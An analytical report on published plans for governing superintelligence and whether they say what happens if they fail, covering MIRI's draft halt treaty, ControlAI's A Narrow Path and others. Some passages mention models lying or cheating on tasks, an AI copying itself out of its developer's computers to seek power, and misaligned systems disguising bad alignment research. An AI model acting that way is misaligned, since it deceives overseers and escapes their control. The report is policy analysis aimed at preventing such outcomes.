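# What Published AI Transition Plans Say Happens If They Fail

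## The six documents, and how to tell a fallback from a safeguard

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that substantially exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several large companies are trying to. Over the past few years, companies, research institutes and campaign groups have published plans for getting through its arrival without a catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says that many experts see around a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. It also cites Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who has put the chance of something going badly wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25%.

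A plan of this kind usually depends on one thing going right, such as the United States and China signing a treaty, or researchers learning how to make very capable systems do what their developers want. This is the plan's main route, and it might not happen. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by three of OpenAI's leaders, argues that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be risky and difficult, and concludes, "So we have to get it right." If they don't get it right, or if the treaty is never signed, what would the plan have everyone do next?

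A fallback is a different course of action that a plan prescribes once its main route has failed. Plans also contain much that looks like a fallback but isn't, so identifying one requires a strict test, and stating that test requires a few terms.

### Alignment, halts and counting computation

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Alignment is hard partly because nobody writes a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. An automated training process sets the hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, that produce it. As Scher and colleagues explain, no engineer can then adjust the weights by hand to give the system a particular goal. Checking the result is also hard. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares the problem to chess, where a novice has very little chance of spotting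 a grandmaster's bad moves, although a grandmaster easily spots a novice's.

Much of the disagreement between the plans comes from an open dispute over how hard alignment will be. In 2023, Anthropic took seriously every possibility from "very easy" to "impossible". Scher and colleagues want a halt because they think developers are not on track to solve the problem in time.

A halt is an internationally enforced stop to AI development that advances towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want people to keep access to current, safe AI applications during a halt. A halt would have to bind all frontier developers at once, meaning all companies that train AI systems at or near the highest capability available at the time. Two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have each paused or delayed training, but their decisions did not bind other companies. OpenAI paused training and evaluation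 of its most capable models in September 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported a training delay at Anthropic that November.

No government would stop on a rival's word alone, so a halt needs verification, a way for each party to an agreement to check that the others comply. Most proposals start with hardware, because AI chips are expensive and specialised and a frontier developer needs thousands of them, which gives inspectors something to look for.

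Scher and colleagues would then measure the scale of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. They would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is twenty times the limit. A verifier can learn a lot by counting chips, because reaching the limit in a reasonable time takes many of them. One chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 32 years of continuous use to reach 10²⁴, while a thousand would need less than two weeks. Those chips have to be manufactured, and they draw power when they run.

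FLOP is an imperfect measure of a model's capability because it only measures the size of the training run. Algorithms and data keep improving, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would reach dangerous capabilities.

The definitions of superintelligence also vary a little. Scher and colleagues require it to beat humans at *all* cognitive tasks. OpenAI's 2023 statement places it well above artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's Charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". These differences hardly matter for the question of what to do after a failure.

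### Who wrote what, and for whom

The 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, is a draft treaty accompanied by a long argument. Governments would carry it out, above all those of the United States and China, which would lead the coalition that imposes the halt. The MIRI team concede that the political will for this does not exist today, but they want the text ready for when it does.

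*A Narrow Path* (2024) is a policy plan for governments, written by the staff of ControlAI, a campaign group. The first of its three phases consists of laws and institutions that would keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is a national security paper, also addressed to states. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. The paper's central idea is deterrence. A state that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

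*Core views on AI safety*, published by Anthropic on 8 March 2023, sets out the company's research strategy. The actions it describes are mostly Anthropic's own, and they depend on whether safe AI proves easy, difficult or impossible to build. Anthropic endorsed the saying that "planning is indispensable, but plans are useless" and called its research plans short-term bets. The essay is old by the standards of the field, and Anthropic's leadership has written more since. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for AI legislation and lists steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily.

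OpenAI has set out its position in several short statements, partly on the company's behalf and partly addressed to governments. The oldest is the Charter, which Euronews (2026) dates to 2018. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever signed the 2023 statement on governance. Three more followed in 2026: *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) in April, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) in June, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. A further policy statement from the same year commits OpenAI to advocating global standards on when development should slow or stop. The order matters because a company can drop a promise by not repeating it. Euronews did not find the Charter's promise to step aside for another project in the April principles, though OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June.

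*AI 2027*, published by the nonprofit AI Futures Project on 3 April 2025, differs from the other five documents because it is a scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues tell the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, period by period, and give it two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". They state that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal is predictive accuracy, so no one is meant to carry it out. Readers are still tempted to treat the slowdown ending as a plan. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* describes that ending as containing "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles", a criticism that would be much more serious if the ending were a plan.

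In July 2026, the same group published a recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox introduce as what the team thinks should happen instead. Axios' *First look* reports that it calls for a verified slowdown between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote much of the prose of *AI 2027*, recalls in *Introducing Plan A* that Kokotajlo wanted the plan to serve as a minimum standard that voters could hold a politician's AI proposals against. The 2025 scenario is a separate document and contains none of this advice.

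The six documents do such different jobs that a gap matters more in some than in others. A treaty sets out what its parties do once they have signed. Nobody expects an arms control treaty to include an article on what happens if no state joins, so the lack of one in MIRI's draft is weak evidence of what MIRI thinks. It is fairer to look for a fallback in the argument and appendices around the draft. A forecast doesn't need to give advice. But Hendrycks and colleagues say that the situation demands "a comprehensive strategy" and that they are proposing one, and ControlAI's staff describe *A Narrow Path* as their best attempt at a comprehensive plan. People who claim that much owe readers an account of what to do if their plan fails. The companies fall in between. OpenAI called its 2023 ideas "initial thinking", which was a decent excuse for gaps in May 2023 but is a weaker one three years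 later for a company that is building the technology.

### The test

A provision is a fallback if a reader can find three things in it:

1. the failure, meaning the event or evidence that shows the main route has failed;
2. a different action, something other than carrying on along the main route;
3. who takes that action.

A provision with all three gets the grade "full". One or two of them make it "partial", and zero makes it "none".

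A fallback needs a stated failure condition, a different action, and someone responsible for taking it. Without a stated failure condition, people can keep believing in the main route indefinitely. AI may make this worse than usual, because, as Anthropic warned, the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. The action has to be different because everybody was already trying to make the main route work. Someone has to be responsible for it because people can sincerely agree that someone ought to stop without stopping themselves. Scher and colleagues describe developers who fear the outcome and race anyway as stuck in a collective action problem.

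Safeguards, which are measures inside the main route that make its failure less likely, cause the most confusion. For instance, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states place AI datacentres far from population centres, as one of several measures to keep deterrence stable. That may be good advice, but it gives no guidance on what to do if deterrence breaks down.

Enforcement against violators is also a safeguard, though it can sound drastic enough to be mistaken for a fallback. MIRI's draft agreement provides for sanctions and, if necessary, for disrupting a forbidden project. A coalition that sanctions a violator still exists, and the plan is working as intended. The plan has failed when states can't reach an agreement or can't hold one together.

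A plain description of failure gets a grade of "none". An author can spend pages on how humans might lose control of AI without asking anyone to do anything once that starts. Such a passage contains one of the three parts, a failure, but a failure counts towards the grade only where the author treats it as an occasion for somebody to act.

Take an invented dam above a town. The main route is that the wall holds. The engineers have built a spillway, a channel that carries off water when the reservoir gets too high. It has a trigger and it does something, so it resembles a fallback, but after it has done its work the dam is still standing and the town is still relying on it. The spillway is a safeguard. (A fine for drilling holes in the wall would be enforcement.)

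The county has also ordered the sheriff to evacuate the town if the instruments show that the wall has shifted by more than five centimetres. This is a full fallback because it includes a failure (the shifted wall), a different action (leaving), and a person responsible for carrying it out (the sheriff). If the county had written only that somebody should clear the town if the wall shifts, the fallback would be partial because nobody in particular would be responsible. "If the wall shifts, something must be done" would also be partial, since it includes only the failure. Because partial fallbacks can lack different parts, it is useful to check what is missing from each one.

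The last example is a road sign that reads "Danger: dam may burst". A driver who reads it learns what could happen but not what anyone will do, so the sign counts as "none".

The grades measure what is written in the documents, so a full fallback can still be a bad one. The county's order passes the test even if nobody reads the instruments at night or the only road out of town runs along the foot of the dam.

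## MIRI: what follows if no international halt is agreed

MIRI's plan could fail because governments sign a halt agreement but can't maintain it, or because they never sign one. Scher and colleagues plan for problems under a signed agreement in detail, down to the number of hours an accused state has to acknowledge a complaint. For the case where nobody signs, they mostly offer ways to make signing more likely later.

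### Why MIRI wants a halt

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's techniques would cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues share this worry, but they think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. Regulators, for example in the nuclear industry, already demand strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

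MIRI expects alignment to fail mainly because developers have struggled with easier problems. People can get around a model's restrictions with carefully worded inputs, and models sometimes lie to users or cheat on tasks despite developers' best efforts to prevent it. MIRI thinks the harder problems are likely to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a mistake.

Putting better people in charge therefore wouldn't help much, because if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a licensing authority doesn't either. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also reject a joint international AI project because a well-meaning team would know no more about alignment than a reckless one.

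MIRI wants nobody to build superintelligence until researchers have solved the alignment problem, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the halt, including an alignment field with a years-long record of success and a single, globally monitored development project. Every country would have to take part in the halt, because those that carried on would overtake those that stopped. Scher and colleagues expect a pause by the United States alone to delay superintelligence by around six months, and a deal between the United States and China that was not enforced elsewhere to delay it by perhaps a couple of years.

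MIRI acknowledges that under a halt, people would go without useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and governments could abuse the new surveillance powers. It accepts these drawbacks because it thinks the AI race is worse.

### What the signatories would have to do

The draft dates from November 2025, and Scher and colleagues published it again in a conference's proceedings in July 2026.

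The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could act only by consensus and would be open to other states later. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips and approve training runs day to day, and any Council member could veto its decisions.

As described earlier, the agreement would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor training between 10²² and 10²⁴. A developer in the monitored range would have to let officials examine its code and data, and could begin only after an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, had approved the run in writing. Further training of existing models would have a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP. Without this limit, a company could keep improving a model made before the agreement.

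Owners would have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university lab. Hardly any private individual owns that much computing power, and it is too little to complete an illegal training run quickly. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips running at full capacity would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would take two years to reach 10²⁴. A cluster of 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ in under three hours.

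Governments would therefore start with the biggest clusters. They would monitor those above 10,000 H100s from the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and would have two years to cover the rest. Smuggled chips would be among the hardest to find, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China.

The agreement also restricts research, because counting chips only works while dangerous training needs a lot of them. The main targets MIRI lists are methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, training spread over many small sites, and more efficient chips. Medical diagnosis and industrial automation would stay legal. Officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers and placing auditors in some organisations. That might be feasible for the leading companies,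 whose technical staff Scher and colleagues put at around 5,000 people. But they admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers and a new approach to AI would be much harder to catch.

### If a signed agreement breaks down

Under Article XI, a state that suspects another of cheating notifies it, and the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the accuser isn't satisfied, it can take the matter to the Executive Council and ask for an inspection at short notice. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

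An accused Council member could block action against itself, which is a serious problem. The Council acts by consensus, its only initial members are the United States and China, and neither Article III, which sets up the Council, nor Article XI makes an accused member step aside. If American intelligence found signs of a secret Chinese training run, the Council would need China's vote to approve an inspection of the site, and presumably again to declare a violation. The procedure might work well against a country without a seat, but it could deadlock in the case that matters most. The version of the treaty that accompanies the book, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has less of this problem because its council has 15 members and can approve an inspection by majority vote.

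In such a case, the United States and the other leading state would still have their own intelligence operations, and the technical body would have to give both states everything it knew. If the evidence was good enough, the United States could use Article XII, which lets a state act without the Council's permission.

Article XII covers credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence or is about to. Article II defines such attempts broadly, to include unauthorised development that breaks the training limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so training another model on that scale without permission would count as an attempt to build superintelligence.

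Except in an emergency, states would begin with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. They could then take Protective Actions, which can mean sabotaging the project by cyberattack, seizing its chips or destroying its hardware by military force. These actions must be necessary and proportionate. The attacker must publicly name its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a regime. The Council then reviews what happened.

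The parties also promise not to retaliate against a justified Protective Action. This might be the hardest promise in the draft to keep, since a nuclear power would have to let a rival bomb its data centres without striking back. A country outside the agreement has made no such promise. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that saving the human race would justify limited military action against such a country, or even war if it chose to escalate.

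These enforcement provisions are safeguards. Article XV, on withdrawal and duration, comes closer to describing failure. The agreement has no expiry date, but a state can leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. During those 12 months, it must put its large chip clusters and chip-making machines under control approved by the Council, or disable them permanently. After leaving, it can still face Protective Actions if it tries to build superintelligence.

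The draft agreement would require a state that withdraws to give up its chips, but it's hard to see why a state that had decided to race would do that first. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger measures, such as kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, but the draft doesn't include them. It also has no rule that releases the parties still complying if the halt collapses, so they would stay bound unless the Council amended the agreement or they also withdrew and gave up their own chips.

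The halt could fail without any cheating. If researchers found a way to build powerful AI with few chips, inspectors looking for large numbers of chips would miss it. The technical body could lower the thresholds, but Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would not be robust to such a discovery.

Scher and colleagues devote one sentence to what leaders should do if enforcement doesn't work. They write that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence against the risk of nullifying the agreement and building it themselves. They don't say how the two risks compare or what evidence leaders should use to decide.

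It is odd to stop here, because the book's argument implies an answer. If any superintelligence built with current methods kills everyone, nobody gains by building one before a rival does. The choice is difficult only for a leader who thinks their own superintelligence has a decent chance of being safe. Scher and colleagues write for readers who put the risk at 10%, and many of them would think this.

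In a post about what happens if only some countries join, MIRI describes more bluntly how the halt might fail. A state might rush to build superintelligence because it believes it can succeed before others can stop it. Other states would probably try sabotage, but if they had their own chips and weren't sure sabotage would work, they might abandon the agreement and join the race. MIRI proposes getting every country with many AI chips to join early and keeping chips away from the rest. That makes such an attempt less likely, but it doesn't help a government respond to one already under way.

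This provision only partly meets the test. It identifies the failure (the covert project) and who must respond (the leaders), but not what they must do.

### If nobody signs

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. But MIRI says political will can appear quickly, for example after a near miss or a wave of public support.

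Appendix B of the agreement lists steps governments could take now, such as locating the world's AI chips, funding research into hardware that reveals what a chip is doing, and setting up hotlines between Washington and Beijing. They could also refrain from building covert data centres, which would make any later agreement harder to verify. Several of the steps, such as practising a response to AI incidents, would benefit a government even if it never signed a treaty. But Scher and colleagues present the list as groundwork for future agreements, and it contains no instructions for a government that has given up on reaching one.

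Appendix C describes a gradual path to the halt. The United States and China begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. They then exchange confidential information each year about their most important AI systems and notify each other of large training runs. Next they negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them before the full agreement takes effect. Two further stages cover solving the problems of superintelligence and then building it. Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. Each stage leads to the next, and the scenario does not describe what happens if negotiations break down halfway.

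An earlier MIRI document, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025), goes further. It is a research agenda from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, with about 400 questions for other researchers and the US national security community. The team mainly wants humanity to keep the option to halt, which it calls an Off Switch. This is the technical, legal and institutional machinery for shutting down dangerous AI projects worldwide, and governments would build it before agreeing on whether to use it.

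The switch would have several levels. Governments might use it to contain an emergency, such as an AI system that has copied itself out of its developer's computers and is trying to gain power. They might also impose a pause of months to years, or a much longer moratorium. People who disagree about alignment can still agree to build the switch. For example, an official who doesn't fear rogue AI may well want the power to shut down a terrorist group's AI project.

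Yudkowsky and Soares, MIRI's most prominent authors, don't recommend smaller steps that merely keep the option of a shutdown open, although this was the governance team's main request. In a note to their draft treaty, they say that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. They add that the governance team is working on proposals for governments that prefer the smaller steps.

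An Off Switch is probably MIRI's most useful proposal for a world that is not ready to halt. It would make a late agreement easier and improve the response to emergencies. But it only stops superintelligence if it is used, and the agenda has no separate plan for what to do if governments build it but never agree to use it.

### The four trajectories

The agenda also describes four ways the coming years might go and rates the risk of each kind of catastrophe in each. The ratings are the team's own judgement. One of these catastrophes, "bad lock-in", means the world gets permanently stuck with something harmful, such as a global dictatorship.

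| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

In the US National Project, the American government races to superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that too many things have to go right for this to work. The project has to keep its lead, avoid provoking a war, stop others from stealing its models, and then use its advantage to establish stable international control. The superintelligence also has to be aligned, which the paper says would be a miracle.

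Light-Touch resembles the world of 2025, with private companies in charge and little government intervention. The companies race each other and can't protect their models from foreign spies. Developers release powerful models openly, and terrorists could use them to make biological weapons, which are easier to build than to defend against. The team doesn't expect Light-Touch to last, since governments will want more control once AI matters for national security.

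Threat of Sabotage is a version of the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. It works only while each state can see what its rival is doing and act before the rival pulls ahead. MIRI thinks getting enough visibility might take so much cooperation that the arrangement would start to look like an Off Switch.

MIRI calls all three alternatives reckless and dangerous. It also lists drawbacks of the halt it prefers. One is that a halt is "not a complete strategy", because humanity would still have to work out how to proceed afterwards.

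MIRI's ratings imply some advice that it never gives. Threat of Sabotage is rated at least as well as the US National Project in every column, with the same ratings for misuse and war and better ones for loss of control and lock-in. If talks on a halt failed, the ratings would therefore favour mutual deterrence over an American race to superintelligence. Light-Touch is harder to place because its risk of war is lower. The ratings are coarse and nobody should rely on them too heavily, but a government without a treaty would need a ranking of second-best options, and they provide most of one.

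MIRI's team collects questions about how to make each bad trajectory less dangerous and how to get out of it. For a US National Project, it asks how to run the project and how its leaders could recognise that their strategy was too dangerous and change course. For Light-Touch, it asks what modest government measures could calm the race between companies. For a sabotage stand-off, it asks what might move the rivals towards a verified agreement. Most of the ways out lead back to MIRI's main proposal, an international halt, and depend on someone changing their mind in time.

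### Could AI do the alignment research instead?

If human researchers are too slow to solve alignment, a possible second route is for developers to have AI systems do the research. This was the goal of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company has since disbanded, and it is a key focus of Anthropic's alignment researchers.

Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if a company had a detailed plan and far more caution than the field has shown, but they note that no company has published such a plan. They add that early AI systems that do research may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, while more capable ones would have a better chance but would be more dangerous to build. Developers would also have to be able to trust the systems, or else get useful work out of systems they didn't trust. Neither seems likely to Scher and colleagues, who also think it would be difficult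 to know whether developers had achieved either. They call relying on this approach an irresponsible gamble.

*Why I don't believe superalignment will work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that AI systems went from weak to superhuman at the game of Go within days or hours of training. It argues that if general ability can jump like that, there may be no period in which AI is good enough to help but still too weak to be a threat.

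*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the best reply. Its goal is AI systems that do alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Human researchers are few and slow, whereas a developer could run many such systems at high speed. The essay proposes first doing a huge amount of one type of alignment research, then using the results to help automate the more conceptual work safely. It concludes that there is "a real shot" at success, although failure at several points is "unfortunately plausible".

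This reply weakens MIRI's first reason, that systems will be either too weak to help or too strong to be safe. Many expert-level systems working around the clock might get a lot of research done without any of them being a superintelligence. The reply does less to address the problem of trust, because somebody still has to tell good alignment research from research that only looks good, and misaligned systems may have reasons to make that difficult.

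*Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment*, which is fairly sympathetic to automating alignment research, says that pausing for even a few years once AI reaches roughly human level would massively improve the situation. It also says that such a pause seems unlikely. Automation therefore looks best when combined with a shorter version of the halt MIRI wants. This is a decent argument against insisting on a halt of decades, but it is less encouraging if nobody pauses at all.

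MIRI makes a case for preferring a halt to automated research, which may well be an irresponsible gamble by comparison. But once the halt has failed, somebody is going to build these systems anyway, and the alternative to automation is to build them with less alignment research. MIRI admits that automation might improve the odds, so its objection doesn't show that a developer should refuse to automate research at that point.

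### Is there any advice for a world without a halt?

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer dozens of readers' questions, and most of their answers return to the need for a halt. The book argues against waiting to see what happens, because nobody knows where the dangerous thresholds are. It allows that a smaller disaster might serve as a warning, but only if governments have prepared for it.

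*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* says that governments may eventually become unable to prevent superintelligence. Its plan assumes that the world stops AI development soon. It mentions other plans that don't rely on this assumption, but doesn't describe them. It says they would be harder to carry out, restrict personal freedom more and be more likely to fail.

Yudkowsky and Soares also recommend investing in enhancing adult human intelligence. They prefer this to training ever larger models as a way to eventually reach smarter-than-human AI, but they don't present it as an emergency measure in case the AI race continues.

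*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also lists research questions, some of which assume that the halt hasn't happened. One is which research a US National Project should give to its AI systems once they can automate safety work, which is a version of the route that MIRI rejects. Another is what safety plan would let a project either build aligned AI or notice that its approach is too dangerous. The agenda also labels questions that are best left to government officials or AI developers. This earns a partial grade because the agenda identifies a failure and people to respond to it, but what they should do is still a research question, which should be answered before an official takes charge of such a project.

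## A Narrow Path: what each phase does if another fails

Like MIRI, ControlAI wants a long stop to the development of superintelligence, but it would start with national laws instead of an agreement between the United States and China. Its plan has three phases, and each assumes that the one before it has worked, so a government whose laws have failed can't turn to the next phase for help.

### The three phases

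In Phase 0, "Safety", *A Narrow Path* urges countries to immediately pass laws banning the development of superintelligence for 20 years. National regulators would license the most powerful models, and countries would back up the rules with a treaty. Phase 1, "Stability", adds international institutions to keep these measures from collapsing when countries compete or when a government or private group goes rogue. It also includes GUARD, a joint international AI project. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", researchers would develop a science of intelligence, including ways to measure it, and use it to build AI that people can control.

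Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs ControlAI, explained this order in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He said the first job is to "stop dying". If that succeeds, humanity has to deal with competition between countries and companies. Only then can it work on transformative AI, by which he means powerful tools for economic growth and science, not superintelligence.

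Miotti put superintelligence 3 to 15 years away, which is between 2027 and 2039 counting from the plan's publication in October 2024. He thinks the exact date matters little, because governments are slow and would be in trouble either way if they hadn't planned.

Miotti calls the 20-year figure a "forcing function". A definite number made the writers check whether their measures would hold for that long, not just whether they would help a bit. He also wanted to allow for the time it takes to build institutions, which people tend to underestimate. Some people he knows think 20 years is too short.

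The phases are sensible as a list of priorities, but they can't substitute for each other. Phase 1 protects the laws passed in Phase 0, so if no country has passed them, there is nothing to protect. Miotti complains that developers can't predict a model's abilities before training it. The Phase 2 science that would fix this would be most valuable if the ban had failed and companies were still training bigger models. A government could fund that research today, but the executive summary strangely puts it after superintelligence has been prevented and the international system is stable.

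### The four conditions, and whether anyone would accept them

Phase 0 is meant to ensure four things, which ControlAI also sets out in the policy briefs it gives to lawmakers:

1. No AIs improving AIs. AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems, particularly ones that humans haven't written directly.
2. No breaking out. A system must not escape the environment its developers have assigned to it. It must also stay out of external systems, even with permission, if the regulator ControlAI proposes considers the access unsafe.
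3. No unbounded AIs. Nobody may develop or deploy a system without a safety case, which is a robust argument that the system won't use its dangerous capabilities.
4. Limits on general intelligence. As the American brief from ControlAI puts it, AI must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks.

There are four conditions because developers can also improve a model without using more computing power to train it. One example Miotti gave the Future of Life Institute is the Chinchilla scaling laws, a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of data it learns from. Another is that OpenAI lets a model do more computation when it answers a question, which a limit on training doesn't cover.

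The first condition has attracted the most criticism. In the comments under *A Narrow Path*, one reader argued that the condition adds little protection beyond the other three, and that it would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. ControlAI replied that it had narrowed the rule to "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation, to exclude most ordinary software. The counterargument was that optimisation produces nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT.

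The critic has the stronger argument. An exemption for hand-written software helps most programmers, but frontier developers would lead the opposition, and their models are all found systems. It is also unclear how much AI help the plan allows. It would let an AI system correct typos or write trivial functions, but not play a major part in AI research. Programmers often have an AI system draft a function and then edit it themselves, and no one knows how many such functions add up to a major part.

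ControlAI included the condition to stop AI systems from improving each other faster than people can supervise. If that happened, regulators would have much less time to notice that one of their other limits was too loose. The condition may well be the hardest to get through a legislature, but without it, the other three would need to work almost immediately.

The same critic would have preferred a plan with a lower "safety tax" (the burden on developers of making AI safe) and more reactive policy, which presumably means rules that take effect once a danger appears. To write such rules, ControlAI would have to name the dangers in advance and decide who responds to them, which would bring the plan closer to having a fallback.

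### What the plan provides when something goes wrong

If a company breaks the rules, the regulator can stop a training run or a whole project, permanently revoke a licence, fire the team and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases it can dissolve the company and auction its assets. These powers are safeguards because the ban stays in force after the regulator uses them.

In an emergency, the developer or the company that supplies its computing power may have to shut a model down. This is closer to a safeguard within the main plan than a fallback, because it removes one dangerous model from a system of rules that otherwise works. Like a fallback, though, it has a triggering event, an action and somebody to carry it out. If the model were already a superintelligence, the main plan would have failed, and the shutdown would help only if the model hadn't yet copied itself somewhere else.

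One reader of *A Narrow Path* worried that companies would be slow to use a kill switch because using it would cost them money. The reader suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator shut them down needlessly. On reflection, the reader thought ControlAI already intended something like this, with controls built into the chips themselves. Shutdowns by companies, on this reading, were a stopgap until those controls became common.

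The limits might be too loose. ControlAI proposes an AI Safety Board to define the thresholds and the capabilities that require a licence, so that the rules can change as AI does. This safeguard depends on the board noticing the problem. A company could train several models that each stay below the limit and then merge them into a more capable one. Another reader of the plan thought its main weakness was that better algorithms can get around limits on hardware, a weakness MIRI concedes in its own agreement. If the board learned of such an algorithm only after somebody had used it, it would tighten the threshold too late.

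Countries might also decline to join. In June 2025 Apart Research held an event where participants red-teamed the plan, meaning they looked for its weak points. According to Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, one participant, Gideon Daniel Giftson T, examined all six of the plan's policies and found that states need more incentives to sign the treaty, and a reviewer agreed. MIRI at least tells signatories to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against states that stay outside its agreement.

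A country might join the treaty and later defect. ControlAI deals with this risk in Phase 1, when the treaty system already exists, which is probably too late. A country that relies on imported chips has a good reason to comply, because it could lose access to them. The United States has little to fear from this, and China will have less to fear as it learns to make advanced chips in large numbers. The temptation to leave could therefore grow during the 20 years that members are supposed to stay.

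Defection could also begin without a decision by a national government. A Narrow Path calls for regulators with adequate independence from politicians, which is unrealistic in China, where regulators answer to the Party and local officials like to protect successful companies. After China began a campaign against air pollution in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors. Officials in a city with a leading AI company might act the same way. China's civil nuclear industry is a more hopeful precedent. International inspectors work there alongside Chinese agencies that are also part of Party-led ministries, so a treaty might work better if it required competent regulators and outside checks instead of independence.

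Finally, the 20 years might run out before the science is ready. Miotti agreed with a Future of Life Institute interviewer's suggestion that the world should wait as long as it takes to understand and align these systems, and that 20 years is a number for people to rally around. So ControlAI would presumably want to extend the ban, but that would repeat the original plan instead of providing a fallback. A government in year 19 would also want to know what to do if the other parties refused.

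Giftson found no planning in A Narrow Path for black-swan events (rare, extreme surprises). He proposed oversight starting with chip manufacture, and a moratorium on general AI systems until the tools for analysing them catch up. He didn't claim this would guarantee 20 years without superintelligence, but he thought it would leave the world better placed to deal with one if somebody built it anyway. Preparing for that possibility is the right problem to work on, though a moratorium is a stronger version of what ControlAI already wants.

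*An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*, an earlier proposal that Miotti co-wrote, would ban AI systems above an agreed amount of computing power and have emergency response plans developed and tested. Governments could write and rehearse such plans even if they passed none of the laws in Phase 0.

The executive summary of *A Narrow Path* gets a grade of "none". It mentions that rivalry and rogue development could make the measures collapse, and it proposes institutions to prevent this. It offers no alternative plan if the measures collapse anyway. An executive summary has to leave a lot out, but its main audience is policymakers, who would have to act if that happened.

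### "With correct execution"

The promises in Phases 0 and 1 both start with the words "with correct execution". If countries carry out each phase correctly, Phase 0's measures should prevent superintelligence for 20 years, and Phase 1's oversight system should not collapse.

ControlAI had a good reason to write the plan this way. It wanted to settle whether the plan would work if people followed it, which is a separate question from whether they will. Miotti compares the exercise to a mathematical proof, where one assumes that every measure is in place and checks whether the conclusion follows. Many AI policies would fail this check. For example, a law requiring companies to publish safety reports wouldn't prevent superintelligence even if every company obeyed it.

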